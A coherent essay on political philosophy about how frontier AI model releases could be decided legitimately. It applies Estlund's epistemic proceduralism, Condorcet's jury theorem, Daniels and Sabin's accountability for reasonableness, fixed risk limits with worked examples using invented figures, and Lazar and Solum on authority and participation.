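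The company might reply that its staff know the model best and should therefore decide. Estlund calls this the expert/boss fallacy and answers, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people haven't consented to rule by anybody, so reasonable people must be able to accept any claim to rule based on superior knowledge. Outsiders can reasonably doubt that people who profit from a release will judge it impartially, even if those people are the best judges. Experts can still give evidence to whoever decides, as they do in court.

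Estlund's account of where authority comes from is harder to apply to a release. He argues that if it would be wrong for people to refuse consent to an authority, they are bound as though they had consented. He thinks this applies to a jury system that everyone can recognise as accurate. But he says the argument doesn't work for every kind of consent, and is plausible for authority "rather than coercion or other invasive actions". The argument fits a duty on the company to obey the public body well. Permission to expose Dana to a risk of death looks more like permission for an invasive action, so it would need a further argument.

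### Do we need accuracy to prefer a vote?

A less controversial reason to prefer a vote to a coin is that a vote tends to select what most people think best. If five of the panel's seven members want to hold a model back, a majority vote holds it back, while a coin releases it half the time. Someone can prefer the vote for this reason without believing that the five are wiser than the two.

Estlund would answer that this reply adds a standard to fairness, that outcomes should match what more people want. He is right, but the reply still shows that the added standard need not be accuracy. It is most convincing when the panel is choosing how much risk to accept. When the question is whether attackers could use the model to disable a hospital, the opinion of most members is worth following only if they tend to be right.

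The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives fair procedure a larger role. Estlund (2000) reports in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement* that Waldron thinks people of good faith disagree even about what justice is, so nobody can base a law's authority on the claim that legislatures tend to make just laws. He bases that authority instead on a majority vote, after discussion, that treats everybody's view fairly. Waldron considers a version of the coin objection in which a lottery picks one person's view at random. He replies that a majority vote gives each person a greater chance of determining the outcome.

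The arithmetic supports Waldron's claim that each person has a greater chance of being decisive under majority rule than in a lottery. In a group of 11, a voter decides the outcome if the other 10 split evenly. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this is 252/1,024, or about 25 per cent. The chance of her view being drawn in the lottery is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. But Estlund asks why a greater chance of being decisive should matter, since the lottery already treats everybody equally. He adds that a voter's chance of being decisive shrinks as the group grows. It is 50 per cent with only three voters, so Waldron's reason favours tiny legislatures, whereas he wants large and varied ones.

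Large assemblies let more arguments compete, and Waldron values that. Estlund compares this competition to having people throw darts at a board marked with the options and adopting the option that gets the most darts. Everybody has an equal opportunity to use whatever skill they have. If persuasive speakers deserve more influence than good darts players, it must be because persuasion has something to do with good reasons.

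Estlund also thinks Waldron's argument from disagreement undermines Waldron's own conclusion, because people disagree about majority rule too. If any good-faith objection could defeat a basis for authority, nothing would have authority, not even a fair vote. Waldron therefore has to treat some sincere objections as unreasonable, so he can't dismiss accuracy merely because people dispute it.

Waldron's better argument is that we can't tell whether a procedure is accurate if we don't agree on what a right answer is. Estlund replies that scientists are normally in this position. They can't look up the truth to check a method, so they argue that the method would tend to find it, whatever it turned out to be. They can also rely on the method's record with other questions. This is a good reply about estimates of risk. A regulator could give the panel anonymized test results for older models and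 compare its predictions with what happened after those models were released. But no similar record could show whether the panel is good at deciding how much risk is acceptable, and Waldron's doubt remains strong on that question.

Ben Saunders, another political philosopher, argues that fairness still matters where people reasonably disagree, and that Estlund leaves it no independent role. In 1997 Estlund required a legitimate procedure to be fair as well as accurate, but in *Democratic Authority* he gives fairness "little or no role". He still presumes that nobody should have more authority than anybody else without a justification that all reasonable people can accept, and he grants that a fair procedure is worth something. His view may therefore differ little from Saunders's in practice.

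*Fairness between competing claims* (Saunders, 2010) also suggests a more basic reply to the coin toss. Saunders criticises the philosopher John Broome for treating fairness as a matter of how well people's claims are satisfied relative to one another, whether or not anybody's claim is satisfied. If Saunders is right and people have a claim to be heard, then tossing a coin isn't the fairest procedure, because nobody is heard.

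### How much better than a coin?

"Better than random" is a low standard. Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, imagines a court that decides guilt with a weighted coin and gets 50.01 per cent of verdicts right. He expects nobody would regard its verdicts as legitimate, and mentions the outrage over footage of American police officers tossing a coin to decide whether to arrest a speeding driver. The example is a little unfair to Estlund, who also requires a procedure to be about the best that reasonable people could accept. The weighted coin fails that requirement because an ordinary trial is much better. But Monaghan's point matters where even the best procedure is poor, which may be true of frontier AI.

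Monaghan uses "instrumental proceduralism" for any view on which a tendency to reach right results is one of the conditions a procedure must meet. He thinks the tendency has to be strong. To see why, suppose that 100 models come up for release and 10 of them are dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous model is as bad as holding back 100 safe ones. (All these figures are invented.) On average, different ways of deciding would have these results:

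| Way of deciding | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back | Correct decisions | Total harm, in safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 10 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | 45 | 50% | 545 |
| A panel that is right 60% of the time | 4 | 36 | 60% | 436 |
| Hold everything back | 0 | 90 | 10% | 90 |
| A panel that is right 95% of the time | 0.5 | 4.5 | 95% | 54.5 |

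The 60 per cent panel beats the coin but still does almost five times as much harm as holding everything back. A panel would have to be right about 92 per cent of the time to be worth consulting. Releasing everything is the worst policy, even though it gives 90 correct decisions out of 100. Estlund allows for this by weighting decisions by their importance, so that a good procedure must above all avoid the gravest outcomes. With such weights, though, a coin isn't always the right benchmark.

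Monaghan adds that a generally reliable procedure confers no legitimacy in cases where its failure was predictable. The Mercator map correctly shows that Germany is larger than Belgium, but it also makes Greenland look about as large as Africa. Similarly, a panel might have an excellent record with models that resemble earlier ones but fail predictably when a model has a new kind of ability. Its record then wouldn't justify approving such a model.

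His other condition concerns who suffers from the mistakes. If a court is right 90 per cent of the time but nearly all its errors fall on one minority, members of that minority can reasonably ask why they should obey it. People outside the company's home country could ask the same about a panel that protected that country well but whose mistakes mostly harmed people elsewhere.

### Would more reviewers help?

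In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a result, now called the jury theorem, that seems to offer accuracy cheaply. Suppose each reviewer answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

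If each voter is independently right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 64.8 per cent of the time with three voters, about 75 per cent with 11, and about 98 per cent with 101.

Reviewers of the same model rarely make independent errors, because they tend to read the same test results. If they all follow one test that is right 60 per cent of the time, a group of 101 reviewers is also right 60 per cent of the time. Or suppose a shared blind spot makes them all wrong on the same third of questions, and each is right 90 per cent of the time on the rest, independently of the others. Each reviewer is still right 60 per cent of the time overall.

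| Reviewers | Independent errors | One shared test | A shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 60% | 64.8% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% | 66.6% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% | 66.7% |

With the blind spot, no number of reviewers can do better than two-thirds. Agreement among them also becomes misleading. The chance that a unanimous panel of 11 is right is

(2/3 × 0.9¹¹) / (2/3 × 0.9¹¹ + 1/3) ≈ 0.39.

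When all 11 agree, they are more likely to be wrong than right, because the blind spot is the most common reason they all agree. If their errors were independent, a unanimous answer would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

Estlund doesn't rely on the theorem. He accepts that it can still hold when voters influence one another to some degree, but says that nobody understands well whether real patterns of influence stay within the limits. He is more worried that voters may be worse than random, since people with a systematic prejudice can be wrong nearly every time. When voters are right less than half the time, a majority is even less likely to be right than a single voter. If each of 11 reviewers is right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right about 25 per cent of the time.

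The theorem is also much weaker when there are more than two options, as when a panel can release a model, hold it back or offer it to selected users. In Estlund's example, 1,001 voters each have a 34 per cent chance of picking the best of three options and a 33 per cent chance of picking each of the other two, and the best option wins less than half the time.

Estlund relies on discussion instead. He uses the story of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Asked separately whether the animal is an elephant, each would sensibly say no, and counting their votes would only confirm the mistake. If they describe to one another what they feel, they may well work it out. Discussion helps most when the members of a group know different things. On a release panel, one member may know that a model can plan an attack on a water company, another that its safeguards fail in long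 conversations, and a third that most water companies haven't repaired their software. None of these facts has to be alarming on its own. Estlund admits, though, that groups sometimes talk themselves into a shared error.

### When to draw lots

Estlund's coin objection does not apply to the game that Ana, Ben and Carla played, because there was no right answer that the die could fail to give. The objection therefore counts against using pure procedural justice only where an independent standard exists.

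Lotteries also make sense when people have equal claims to something they can't all have. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, discusses Brighton and Hove, in England, where allocating school places by lottery caused a public outcry. He defends lotteries in such cases because an equal chance can stand in for an equal claim, and he prefers them to auctions because they keep out unjust influences.

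A regulator might face such a case if it capped the total risk from all AI models. Suppose the cap leaves room for one more release, and two companies apply with equally safe and useful models. An auction would favour the richer company, and taking the first application would reward whoever rushed its tests. Drawing lots would avoid both problems. A company could also use a lottery to choose which hospitals get early access to a model to find flaws in their own software, if they all need it equally. In both cases, somebody must already have judged the releases safe enough.

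If a 1 in 50,000 risk and a 1 in 80,000 risk are both within the permitted range, and no argument favours either as the acceptable level, a coin toss can't pick the wrong one. Many people would still dislike the idea, but that doesn't prove there is a right answer. They may suspect that further discussion would turn up a reason to choose one level over the other, or they may want the level that most people prefer.

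## Can fixed limits be combined with a process that decides the rest?

Rawls's quasi-pure procedural justice combines fixed limits with a process, but he only sketched how this would work. Writers on health care and on public agencies' use of AI have developed the idea further, because hospitals and agencies constantly face choices that no principle settles.

### Accountability for reasonableness

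Suppose a health service can afford only one of two treatments (the figures are invented). One gives 20 severely ill people five more years of life each, a total of 100 years. The other gives 600 people with a milder illness three months each, or 150 years. Justice may require that access to care doesn't depend on wealth, but that requirement doesn't settle how much priority the sickest should have over a larger total gain in years of life. The philosopher Norman Daniels thought no available theory was fine-grained enough to answer such questions. As Badano (2017) explains in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, a wide range of answers looks equally just under those theories.

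Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin therefore proposed a process, which they called accountability for reasonableness. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions for it:

- Publicity: the decision-makers publish the grounds for their decisions.
- Relevance: the decisions rest on reasons that the people with a stake in them can agree are relevant.
- Revision: the decision-makers can change a decision in the light of new evidence and arguments, which in practice requires a way to appeal.
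- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

People can agree that a reason is relevant without agreeing with the decision. The families of the 20 patients, for example, can admit that the total number of years matters and still think the service chose wrongly. In *Just health*, Daniels doesn't expect discussion to end in consensus, and accepts that a vote may have to settle the remaining disagreements. But he has reservations about relying on a vote that merely adds up preferences, and wants discussion beforehand so that even the losers can see the winners' reasons as relevant.

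Health systems in Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Sweden have applied the framework, and *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* describes it as arguably the dominant one in health policy. It also has fixed limits. Daniels and Sabin note that general requirements of justice, such as non-discrimination, constrain every decision. A service that gave a treatment only to white patients would act unjustly even if it published its reasons and heard appeals. Badano (2018) describes the usual view as being that principles of justice rule such proposals "off the conversational agenda", a phrase from the medical ethicist Leonard Fleck.

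The bioethicist Annette Rid found Daniels "remarkably unclear" about what makes the resulting decisions fair. In *Justice and procedure*, Rid (2009) concluded that "constrained pure procedural justice" best describes accountability for reasonableness, which is not a standard case of any of Rawls's classic forms. The example of the two treatments fits her term. The discriminatory service is wrong by an independent standard, but no such standard exists for choosing between the 20 patients and the 600, so that choice has to be left to a fair process. Daniels seems to accept her view, since he replied that his own applications of the framework should have made it clear.

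Rid's term means nearly the same as Rawls's "quasi-pure". If they differ, it is because "pure" suggests that the process makes the choice fair within the constraints, whereas Rawls left open whether the losing side might still be right.

Rid also concluded that the four conditions need to be amended and made more detailed. On her reading this is serious, because if the process is what makes a choice fair, a defect in the process makes the choice less fair, and a good result can't make up for it.

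The relevance condition has attracted the most criticism. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which drugs the National Health Service must pay for, shows why. NICE mainly compares a treatment's cost with the healthy years of life it adds. If a treatment's cost-effectiveness falls below a certain mark, NICE needs other reasons to recommend it, such as the severity of the disease. Below a second, lower mark, those reasons must be exceptionally strong. Badano objects that almost anything can count as relevant to value for money, so the list of reasons keeps growing. The framework includes no method for weighing them, so decision-makers fall back on intuition, which can conceal the influence of custom and vested interests. A release panel that found the benefits greater "on balance" might likewise be repeating what the company's sales staff wanted,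 and outsiders would have no way to tell.

Daniels (2018), in *Combining A4R and MCDA in priority setting for health*, responds to the complaint that the framework is vague by combining it with a method for selecting the criteria explicitly. This would at least stop a panel from inventing new reasons to justify its decisions, though the panel would still have to weigh the criteria.

Badano also objects to adding up benefits at all. He argues that when decision-makers let small gains to many people outweigh a large loss to a few, they treat society as though it were one person trading a loss today for a gain tomorrow. This is a strong objection to a release that gives millions of users a little convenience but leads to the death of Dana, the hospital patient. A fixed limit on risk partly answers the objection, because no total of benefits can justify an exception.

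### Three rules for eliminating options

In *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (2025), the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht proposes a mixed procedure for public agencies choosing an AI system. He starts from the fact that such systems rarely do well on everything. The most accurate one may be the hardest to explain, and accuracy and explanation may be incommensurable. Two options are incommensurable if it isn't determinately true that either is better or that they are equally good. This differs from a tie, where a slight improvement to one system would make it the better choice. Someone who can't rank a very accurate system against one that is very easy to explain usually still can't after the accurate one improves by a tenth of a per cent.

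An agency can still discard some options, and de Fine Licht takes three rules for this from decision theory and the philosophy of value.

**Dominance.** Discard an option if another is better in at least one respect and worse in none.

**Supervaluation.** Words such as "fair" and "transparent" have several reasonable definitions. Discard an option if it does worse than another on all of them.

Under **maximality**, the agency discards an option if some alternative is clearly better overall. The economist Amartya Sen, who proposed this rule, held that a choice can be rational without being the best, as long as no alternative is better. For example, one system might be 90 per cent accurate and easy to explain, while another is 90.1 per cent accurate but nobody can explain it. The first doesn't dominate the second, because it is slightly less accurate. But most people would call the first clearly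 better, so the agency could discard the second.

When several options survive, de Fine Licht wants the people concerned to deliberate and then vote. His conditions for the deliberation include the four from health care, and he adds that everyone affected must be included and the terms of cooperation must be fair. He borrows this sequence from Herlitz and Sadek (2021), who argue in *Social choice, nondeterminacy and public reasoning* that independent criteria can eliminate options but can't ground a reasonable choice among the rest. They think public deliberation can ground that choice because it produces new reasons. For instance, a hospital manager might tell a release panel that her staff need three months to repair their software, a need nobody had included in the scores.

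De Fine Licht gives a further reason not to choose at random among the surviving options. Although a single random choice between two permitted options can't go wrong, a series of them can. Suppose an agency can't rank an accurate system against a clear one. It switches from the accurate system to the clear one, and a year later to a slightly less accurate version of the first. Each switch was between options it couldn't rank, but the agency now has a system plainly worse than the one it started with.

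### The Swedish employment service

De Fine Licht applies his procedure to a tool that the Swedish Public Employment Service uses to sort jobseekers. The tool estimates each person's chance of finding work and places them in one of three groups: those who need little help, those suited to a support programme called Prepare and Match, and those who need more intensive help. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but they are instructed to follow the tool in most cases.

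The tool relies on a neural network, a type of model whose workings are hard to inspect. It was right 68 per cent of the time, while a simpler linear model, which caseworkers could explain, was right 66 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have achieved 57 per cent. The difference of two percentage points between the models amounts to 2,000 more correct decisions in every 100,000, and the service makes hundreds of thousands a year. But Swedish authorities have to show how the rules justify their decisions about individuals, which is difficult if nobody knows why the network put a person in a particular group. The service added software that explains predictions afterwards, but the software could give different explanations for the same prediction.

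Dominance eliminates neither model, since the network is more accurate and the linear model is easier to explain. Supervaluation doesn't eliminate either one, because the network did better on every definition of accuracy and the linear model did better on every definition of legal justification. De Fine Licht thinks maximality may favour the linear model, because two points of accuracy are a small gain compared with legality and democratic accountability, but he admits that this isn't clear-cut. The choice would therefore go to a committee of jobseekers, caseworkers, lawyers and others.

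But the service had also tested a combination of a decision tree and six linear models, which people could interpret and was right 74 per cent of the time. If the figures are comparable, this model beats the network on both of the conflicting values, so the committee has no conflict to resolve. De Fine Licht grants that his procedure might have favoured it. He also suggests that there could be compelling reasons to keep the network, because the government had told agencies to adopt AI and such simple models may not count as AI. This is unconvincing, since the government presumably wanted better services rather than neural networks for their own sake.

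The service had none of de Fine Licht's procedures when it introduced the tool, so the case illustrates his rules but is no evidence that they lead to better decisions. It does suggest that a panel should look hard for an option that avoids the trade-off before debating how to make that trade-off.

### Five ways to release a model

A company has a new model and five options, from publishing the weights to keeping the model to itself. The numbers are invented. The benefit is in arbitrary units per year, and it is slightly higher with strong safeguards than with weak ones because hospitals and banks won't use the model unless its safeguards are strong.

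| Option | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Benefit | With a limit of 1 in 1,000 | With a limit of 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 1 in 500 | 100 | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| General access, weak safeguards | 1 in 5,000 | 75 | Dominated | Over the limit |
| General access, strong safeguards | 1 in 20,000 | 80 | Open to choice | Over the limit |
| Selected users only | 1 in 200,000 | 30 | Open to choice | Open to choice |
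| No release | 0 | 0 | Open to choice | Open to choice |

Dominance rules out general access with weak safeguards, because general access with strong safeguards is both safer and more beneficial. It can't rule out open weights, which carry by far the greatest risk, because no other option offers as much benefit. Dominance only compares options with one another, so it can't exclude a terrible option that is the best in some respect. A risk limit of 1 in 1,000 excludes open weights whatever their benefit, and leaves three options for the process to choose among.

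Could the panel calculate the answer instead? It could if it knew how bad a catastrophe is in units of benefit. Call that number H. General access with strong safeguards is then worth 80 − H/20,000 a year, and release to selected users is worth 30 − H/200,000. The two are equal when H is about 1.1 million. Comparing the other options in the same way gives these results:

| If a catastrophe is as bad as losing | The best option is |
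|---|---|
| fewer than about 10,000 units | Open weights |
| about 10,000 to 1.1 million units | General access, strong safeguards |
| about 1.1 million to 6 million units | Selected users only |
| more than 6 million units | No release |

So each of the three options left to the panel corresponds to a different view of how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the good the model would do. Reasonable people could hold any of these views, and no test of the model would show which is right.

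The calculation also shows that a panel doesn't need a separate limit if every reasonable value of H is above about 10,000. Open weights then do worse than strong safeguards at every reasonable value, so supervaluation rules out open weights. The panel does need a fixed limit when people can't agree even on a rough minimum for H, or when they refuse, as many do, to measure deaths and benefits on one scale.

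It also partly answers Badano's worry about intuition. A panel that approves general access with strong safeguards implies that H is below about 1.1 million. If it later refuses to let a rival release a model to selected users, with the same risk and benefit as in the table, it implies that H is above 6 million. There may be a good explanation, but outsiders can now ask about a specific discrepancy.

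Even dominance depends on which effects people count. Suppose the strong safeguards scan users' private conversations, and counting the loss of privacy lowers their benefit from 80 to 70. Weak safeguards, with a benefit of 75, are then riskier but more beneficial, so strong safeguards no longer dominate them and the panel has four options to choose from.

This is also why a panel should apply fixed limits before it eliminates dominated options. If the law forbade the scanning, strong safeguards would be unavailable. A panel that had already discarded weak safeguards as inferior would then have ruled out a permitted option because of a forbidden one. The order doesn't matter if the only limit is on risk, because an option that dominates another is at least as safe, so any limit that excludes it also excludes the other.

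### Moving the limit

If the limit is 1 in 50,000, general access with strong safeguards carries two and a half times the permitted risk. The panel can then choose only between release to selected users and no release, so the greatest benefit it can secure falls from 80 to 30. The company has a new reason to improve its safeguards, because cutting the risk by 60 per cent would bring general access back within the limit.

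Many other changes to the limit would have no effect. The panel chooses among the same three options under any limit stricter than 1 in 500 and no stricter than 1 in 20,000, so people who disagree about whether the limit should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 don't need to settle that in this case. At 1 in a million, "no release" is the only option left, so the panel has nothing to decide.

A limit can also change the choice among options that it doesn't exclude. In *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, Herlitz (2019) shows that procedures risk violating a basic requirement of consistency when they use a second criterion to settle choices that the first leaves open. The requirement is that if an option is the right choice from a list, it should still be the right choice after a different option is removed.

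Suppose the panel has nine members, each member votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Four members want no release. Three prefer general access with strong safeguards, and their second choice is release to selected users. The other two prefer release to selected users. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, all three options are allowed, and "no release" wins by four votes to three and two. With a stricter limit of 1 in 50,000, general access is ruled out and its three supporters switch to release to selected users. That option then beats "no release" by five votes to four, so tightening the limit leads to a release.

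Neither option has become more or less safe, so it is hard to see how both results could be justified. The panel could avoid the problem here by voting on the options in pairs. Release to selected users beats no release by five to four under either limit, and it also beats general access by six to three if the four cautious members prefer the safer of the two. In other cases, pairwise votes can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. Herlitz suggests restricting which second criteria are permissible, using conditions that resemble supervaluation.

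A regulator could make the exact position of a limit matter less by setting two marks, as NICE does. It could forbid any risk above 1 in 1,000, and let the panel approve a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50,000 only for special reasons that the panel has to publish. General access with strong safeguards would need such a reason, for example that hospitals urgently need the model to repair their software. NICE has no absolute limit, since it can fund even a treatment below its lower mark if the reasons are exceptional. Allowing such exceptions is sensible for an expensive drug but riskier when a catastrophe is possible, because a company can nearly always find something exceptional about its newest model.

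### Limits on who bears the risk

Fixed limits can be qualitative as well as numerical. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend the safety case to a broader argument that using a system is ethically acceptable. Their example is an imaginary robotaxi service. The people preparing the argument list who benefits from the taxis, who bears the risks, and whose autonomy the taxis restrict. They then check the service against three rules. No group may bear risk without getting any benefit, nobody who bears risk for a minimal benefit may go uncompensated, and the service may not unduly restrict the autonomy of anyone who bears its risks. If the service breaks a rule and a redesign can't fix that, it shouldn't go ahead.

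The next step is to check that the taxis wouldn't entrench existing inequalities, as they might if disabled people couldn't use them. Specialists and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, then adjust the remaining trade-offs until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Much as in the five-option example, the exclusions come before the process.

The exclusions would give Dana protection that a limit on probability doesn't. General access with strong safeguards is well within a limit of 1 in 1,000, but the exclusions would rule it out if people like her got nothing from the model. Release to selected users might pass if her hospital were one of them. A regulator would need both kinds of limit, since a group can get some benefit from a model and still face an outrageous risk.

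Porter and colleagues' last step is harder to apply to frontier models because it requires agreement rather than a vote. The groups affected by a local taxi service may well agree. But with a model that people use all over the world, some group would probably refuse to agree, so the model would usually not be released.

A more recent proposal, in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026), is closer to the numerical example. Ahn recommends excluding any use of AI that fails certain minimum rights constraints, then comparing the remaining alternatives on several criteria. The constraints are "non-compensatory", meaning that strengths elsewhere can't make up for violating one. The forbidden-boundary principle is a separate rule that AI agents must not take consequential actions outside boundaries people have authorised in advance. Ahn hasn't built or tested the system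 that would enforce it. The two-stage rule is the useful part for release decisions, but the main difficulty is meeting Ahn's requirement that the constraints be "independently justified".

### What justifies the limit?

Suppose a committee chose the limit of 1 in 1,000 by a fair process. If any number it chose would have been acceptable, it could have chosen 1 in 2. If not, there must have been a further limit on what the committee could choose, and somebody has to justify that one too, which seems no easier than justifying the original limit.

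Saying that the committee's process was fair doesn't help. *The ethical canary*, which discusses priorities in health care, points out that people reasonably disagree about principles of procedure too, and that adopting a procedure doesn't remove moral questions such as which reasons are relevant.

One reply is that the limit could be one that everybody can accept. Suppose people's preferred limits range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. They then all agree that a risk above 1 in 1,000 is too high. This is enough to exclude open weights, but not to permit general access with strong safeguards, which has a risk of 1 in 20,000, because those who prefer 1 in a million think that too dangerous. The mixed form may only need agreement on what to exclude, since the process is meant to choose among the remaining options in a way that the losers have reason to accept.

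The word "everybody" causes a difficulty, because one enthusiast who would accept 1 in 100 is enough to loosen the agreed limit tenfold and allow open weights again. Porter and colleagues deal with this by asking what people could *reasonably* reject, and they expect people to look for terms they can justify to others who have interests of their own. The enthusiast can't justify a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe to Dana by saying that he wants the model sooner. But the same test might let Dana reject every option except "no release", and people will disagree about whether that would be reasonable. Badano's complaint about relevance also applies, because a standard of reasonableness vague enough to win general support may exclude very little.

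A second reply is to let an earlier, legitimate process set the limit, and the obvious candidate is a legislature. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a scale for rating AI governance, on which legitimacy is strong if a deliberating legislature has authorised the arrangement and justified it in terms that people with different outlooks could accept. At the bottom are private actors who make the decisions without being accountable to the people affected. A company that sets its own limit would rate close to the bottom, even if the limit is a good one.

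The legislature needs a limit too, so the regress continues, but the question gets easier at each level. The panel has to choose one way of releasing one model, whereas the legislature can choose any number within a range. To limit the legislature, people need to agree only that it may not permit something like a 1 in 2 chance of catastrophe, and hardly anyone disputes that. A regress is harmless if it soon reaches a claim that nearly everyone accepts. A determined sceptic could still ask for a proof of that claim, just as they could ask for a proof that murder should be illegal.

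This reply depends on the legislature being a suitable body. *Who decides who goes first?*, a paper on who should set the criteria for allocating health care, recommends stating the requirements of a fair decision before choosing the decision-maker, because that choice can strengthen or weaken those requirements. A parliament whose members relied on AI companies for campaign money would be a poor choice even if it had full legal authority.

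An earlier process also has to allow for correction, as Daniels and Sabin's revision condition requires. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends letting people petition for changes to the rules and keeping a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any amendments that follow. Because companies could also petition, perhaps while a model is waiting for approval, the legislature could let a successful petition loosen the limit only for later releases. But if new evidence shows that a catastrophe would be much worse than people had thought, a tighter limit should apply to the model awaiting approval too.

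The remaining reply is to take the limit from existing law. De Fine Licht does this by starting from the official values of the Swedish state, such as legality and objectivity, and Daniels and Sabin do it by forbidding discrimination. This works well for general principles. Lawmakers who prohibited discrimination by public bodies meant the ban to cover new kinds of decisions too, such as choosing an AI system.

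It works less well for numerical limits, because the rules for frontier models contain none and a regulator would have to borrow one from another industry. Suppose the catastrophe in the five-option example would kill 100 people. The British nuclear level of 1 in 100,000 a year would permit only two options, no release and access for selected users, while the Canvey Island figure of 1 in 5,000 would also permit general access with strong safeguards. The choice of figure would therefore decide whether the public could use the model, yet officials set both figures without AI in mind. A regulator could still propose one of them as a starting point, provided that the legislature then debated and voted on it as a limit for AI.

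## Who has to take part in the decision?

A panel may choose sensibly among the permitted ways of releasing a model, within a limit on risk that everybody can accept. Dana, the hospital patient who never used the model, may still ask who gave the panel the right to decide for her. The company, expert assessors, an elected government, the public and people in other countries who share the risk all have some claim to take part.

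### Lazar's three questions

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) separates three questions about power over other people that are often confused: what ends it is used for, what process its holders follow, and whether they are the right people to have it. He defines this power as the ability to significantly affect others' interests, options, beliefs or desires, and he also counts exposing them to risks. A company that releases a dangerous model therefore has power over Dana, even though it has never heard of her.

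The question about ends is whether the release does enough good to justify the harm. A process meets Lazar's standard if the decision-makers treat similar cases alike, explain their decisions, let people contest them, and can lose their positions for persistent misconduct. The decision-makers also need authority. Lazar thinks the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more it matters that its authority comes from those people.

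Lazar would object to a chief executive deciding which models to release even if she made the right decision every time. People's safety would depend on her continuing to choose well, which limits their freedom. They would not be her equals, because she would decide what risks they live with and they would have no comparable power over her. They also would not be shaping their common life together. Lazar accepts that good results might outweigh these objections, but he thinks only a proper process and proper authority can fully answer them.

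Lazar gives the example of the phone apps that warned people during the Covid pandemic that they had been near someone infected. A central database of contacts would have helped the officials who traced infections, but reduced privacy somewhat. The apps depended on Bluetooth software from Apple and Google, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that the officials couldn't use in their tracing. Lazar leaves open whether this was the right balance between tracing and privacy, but he finds it deeply counterintuitive that two companies had the authority to decide it when democratic countries had public health authorities.

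Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview was similar. It was cautious and may well have been right, but the company also chose which organisations could use the model to repair their software first and which had to wait. Caution is a good answer to Lazar's question about ends, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was the right body to decide.

A critic could object that this would also require carmakers and novelists to get permission from the strangers they affect. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, suggest a reasonable limit. They apply Lazar's questions to automated decisions about people, and grant that the law has already made many companies' powers legitimate. An employer who hires and fires under national employment law needs no further authority. A new justification is needed when technology changes who has power over whom, or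 what kind of power they have. For example, when American courts adopted COMPAS, a program that scores defendants awaiting trial, its maker gained an influence over their detention that had previously belonged to the state.

Unlike the power to sell software, the power to give thousands of strangers the ability to disable a hospital's computers seems new. Probably few legislatures had it in mind when they wrote ordinary business law.

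### Solum on mistaken judgments

The right to decide matters more because no procedure can guarantee the right answer. The legal philosopher Lawrence Solum starts from this lack of a guarantee in his 2004 article *Procedural justice*, which is about civil lawsuits. Courts make mistakes, and a court that spared no expense to avoid them would be intolerably costly and still make some. So some losing parties will know that the judgment against them is wrong. Solum's "hard question" is why they should obey it anyway.

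The correctness of a judgment can't be the reason it binds the person who loses. Estlund explains why verdicts bind people partly by the fact that courts are accurate on the whole. Solum gives the loser two answers to this kind of argument. She can say that courts may be accurate overall but inaccurate in cases like hers. If the argument is that she would have agreed to such courts in advance, she can also say that she would have asked for more than accuracy, including a right to be heard.

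Solum concludes that a mistaken judgment can bind someone who had a meaningful opportunity to take part, in a process that struck a reasonable balance between accuracy and cost. If the court shut them out, they can always object that it never considered their evidence. They lose that objection if they could have taken part but chose not to.

Solum uses a thought experiment to test whether a hearing matters only because it helps a court find the truth. He imagines a secret criminal court that is perfectly reliable. The defendant is guilty and knows it, but he may not attend or submit anything in his defence. Solum thinks the defendant still has a complaint. The example is not decisive, because real secret courts have such a bad record that it is hard to keep a perfect one in mind when judging the case, and Solum admits that some readers won't share his intuition.

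However, he thinks a right to speak is worthless if the people in charge have made sure that nothing anyone says can change the result. By this standard, inviting comments on a release would have no value if the company had already set a launch date it didn't intend to move.

The analogy between a court judgment and a model release is imperfect, because a court orders the loser to do something and a release doesn't order anyone to do anything. Solum's concern with finality still applies, though. He requires participation only in decisions that bind people for good. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it when people object, but it can't retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The case for hearing people beforehand is therefore strongest for open weights, although a disaster in the first week of a hosted model's release would be just as final for its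 victims.

### A hearing for 8 billion people

If the parties to a lawsuit should have a say in it, it seems that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it too. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. It is workable for a new dam, which mostly affects people who live near the river or use the water. It is harder to apply to a frontier model, which could affect almost everyone. Giving each of the world's 8 billion people one minute to speak to the panel would take about 15,000 years.

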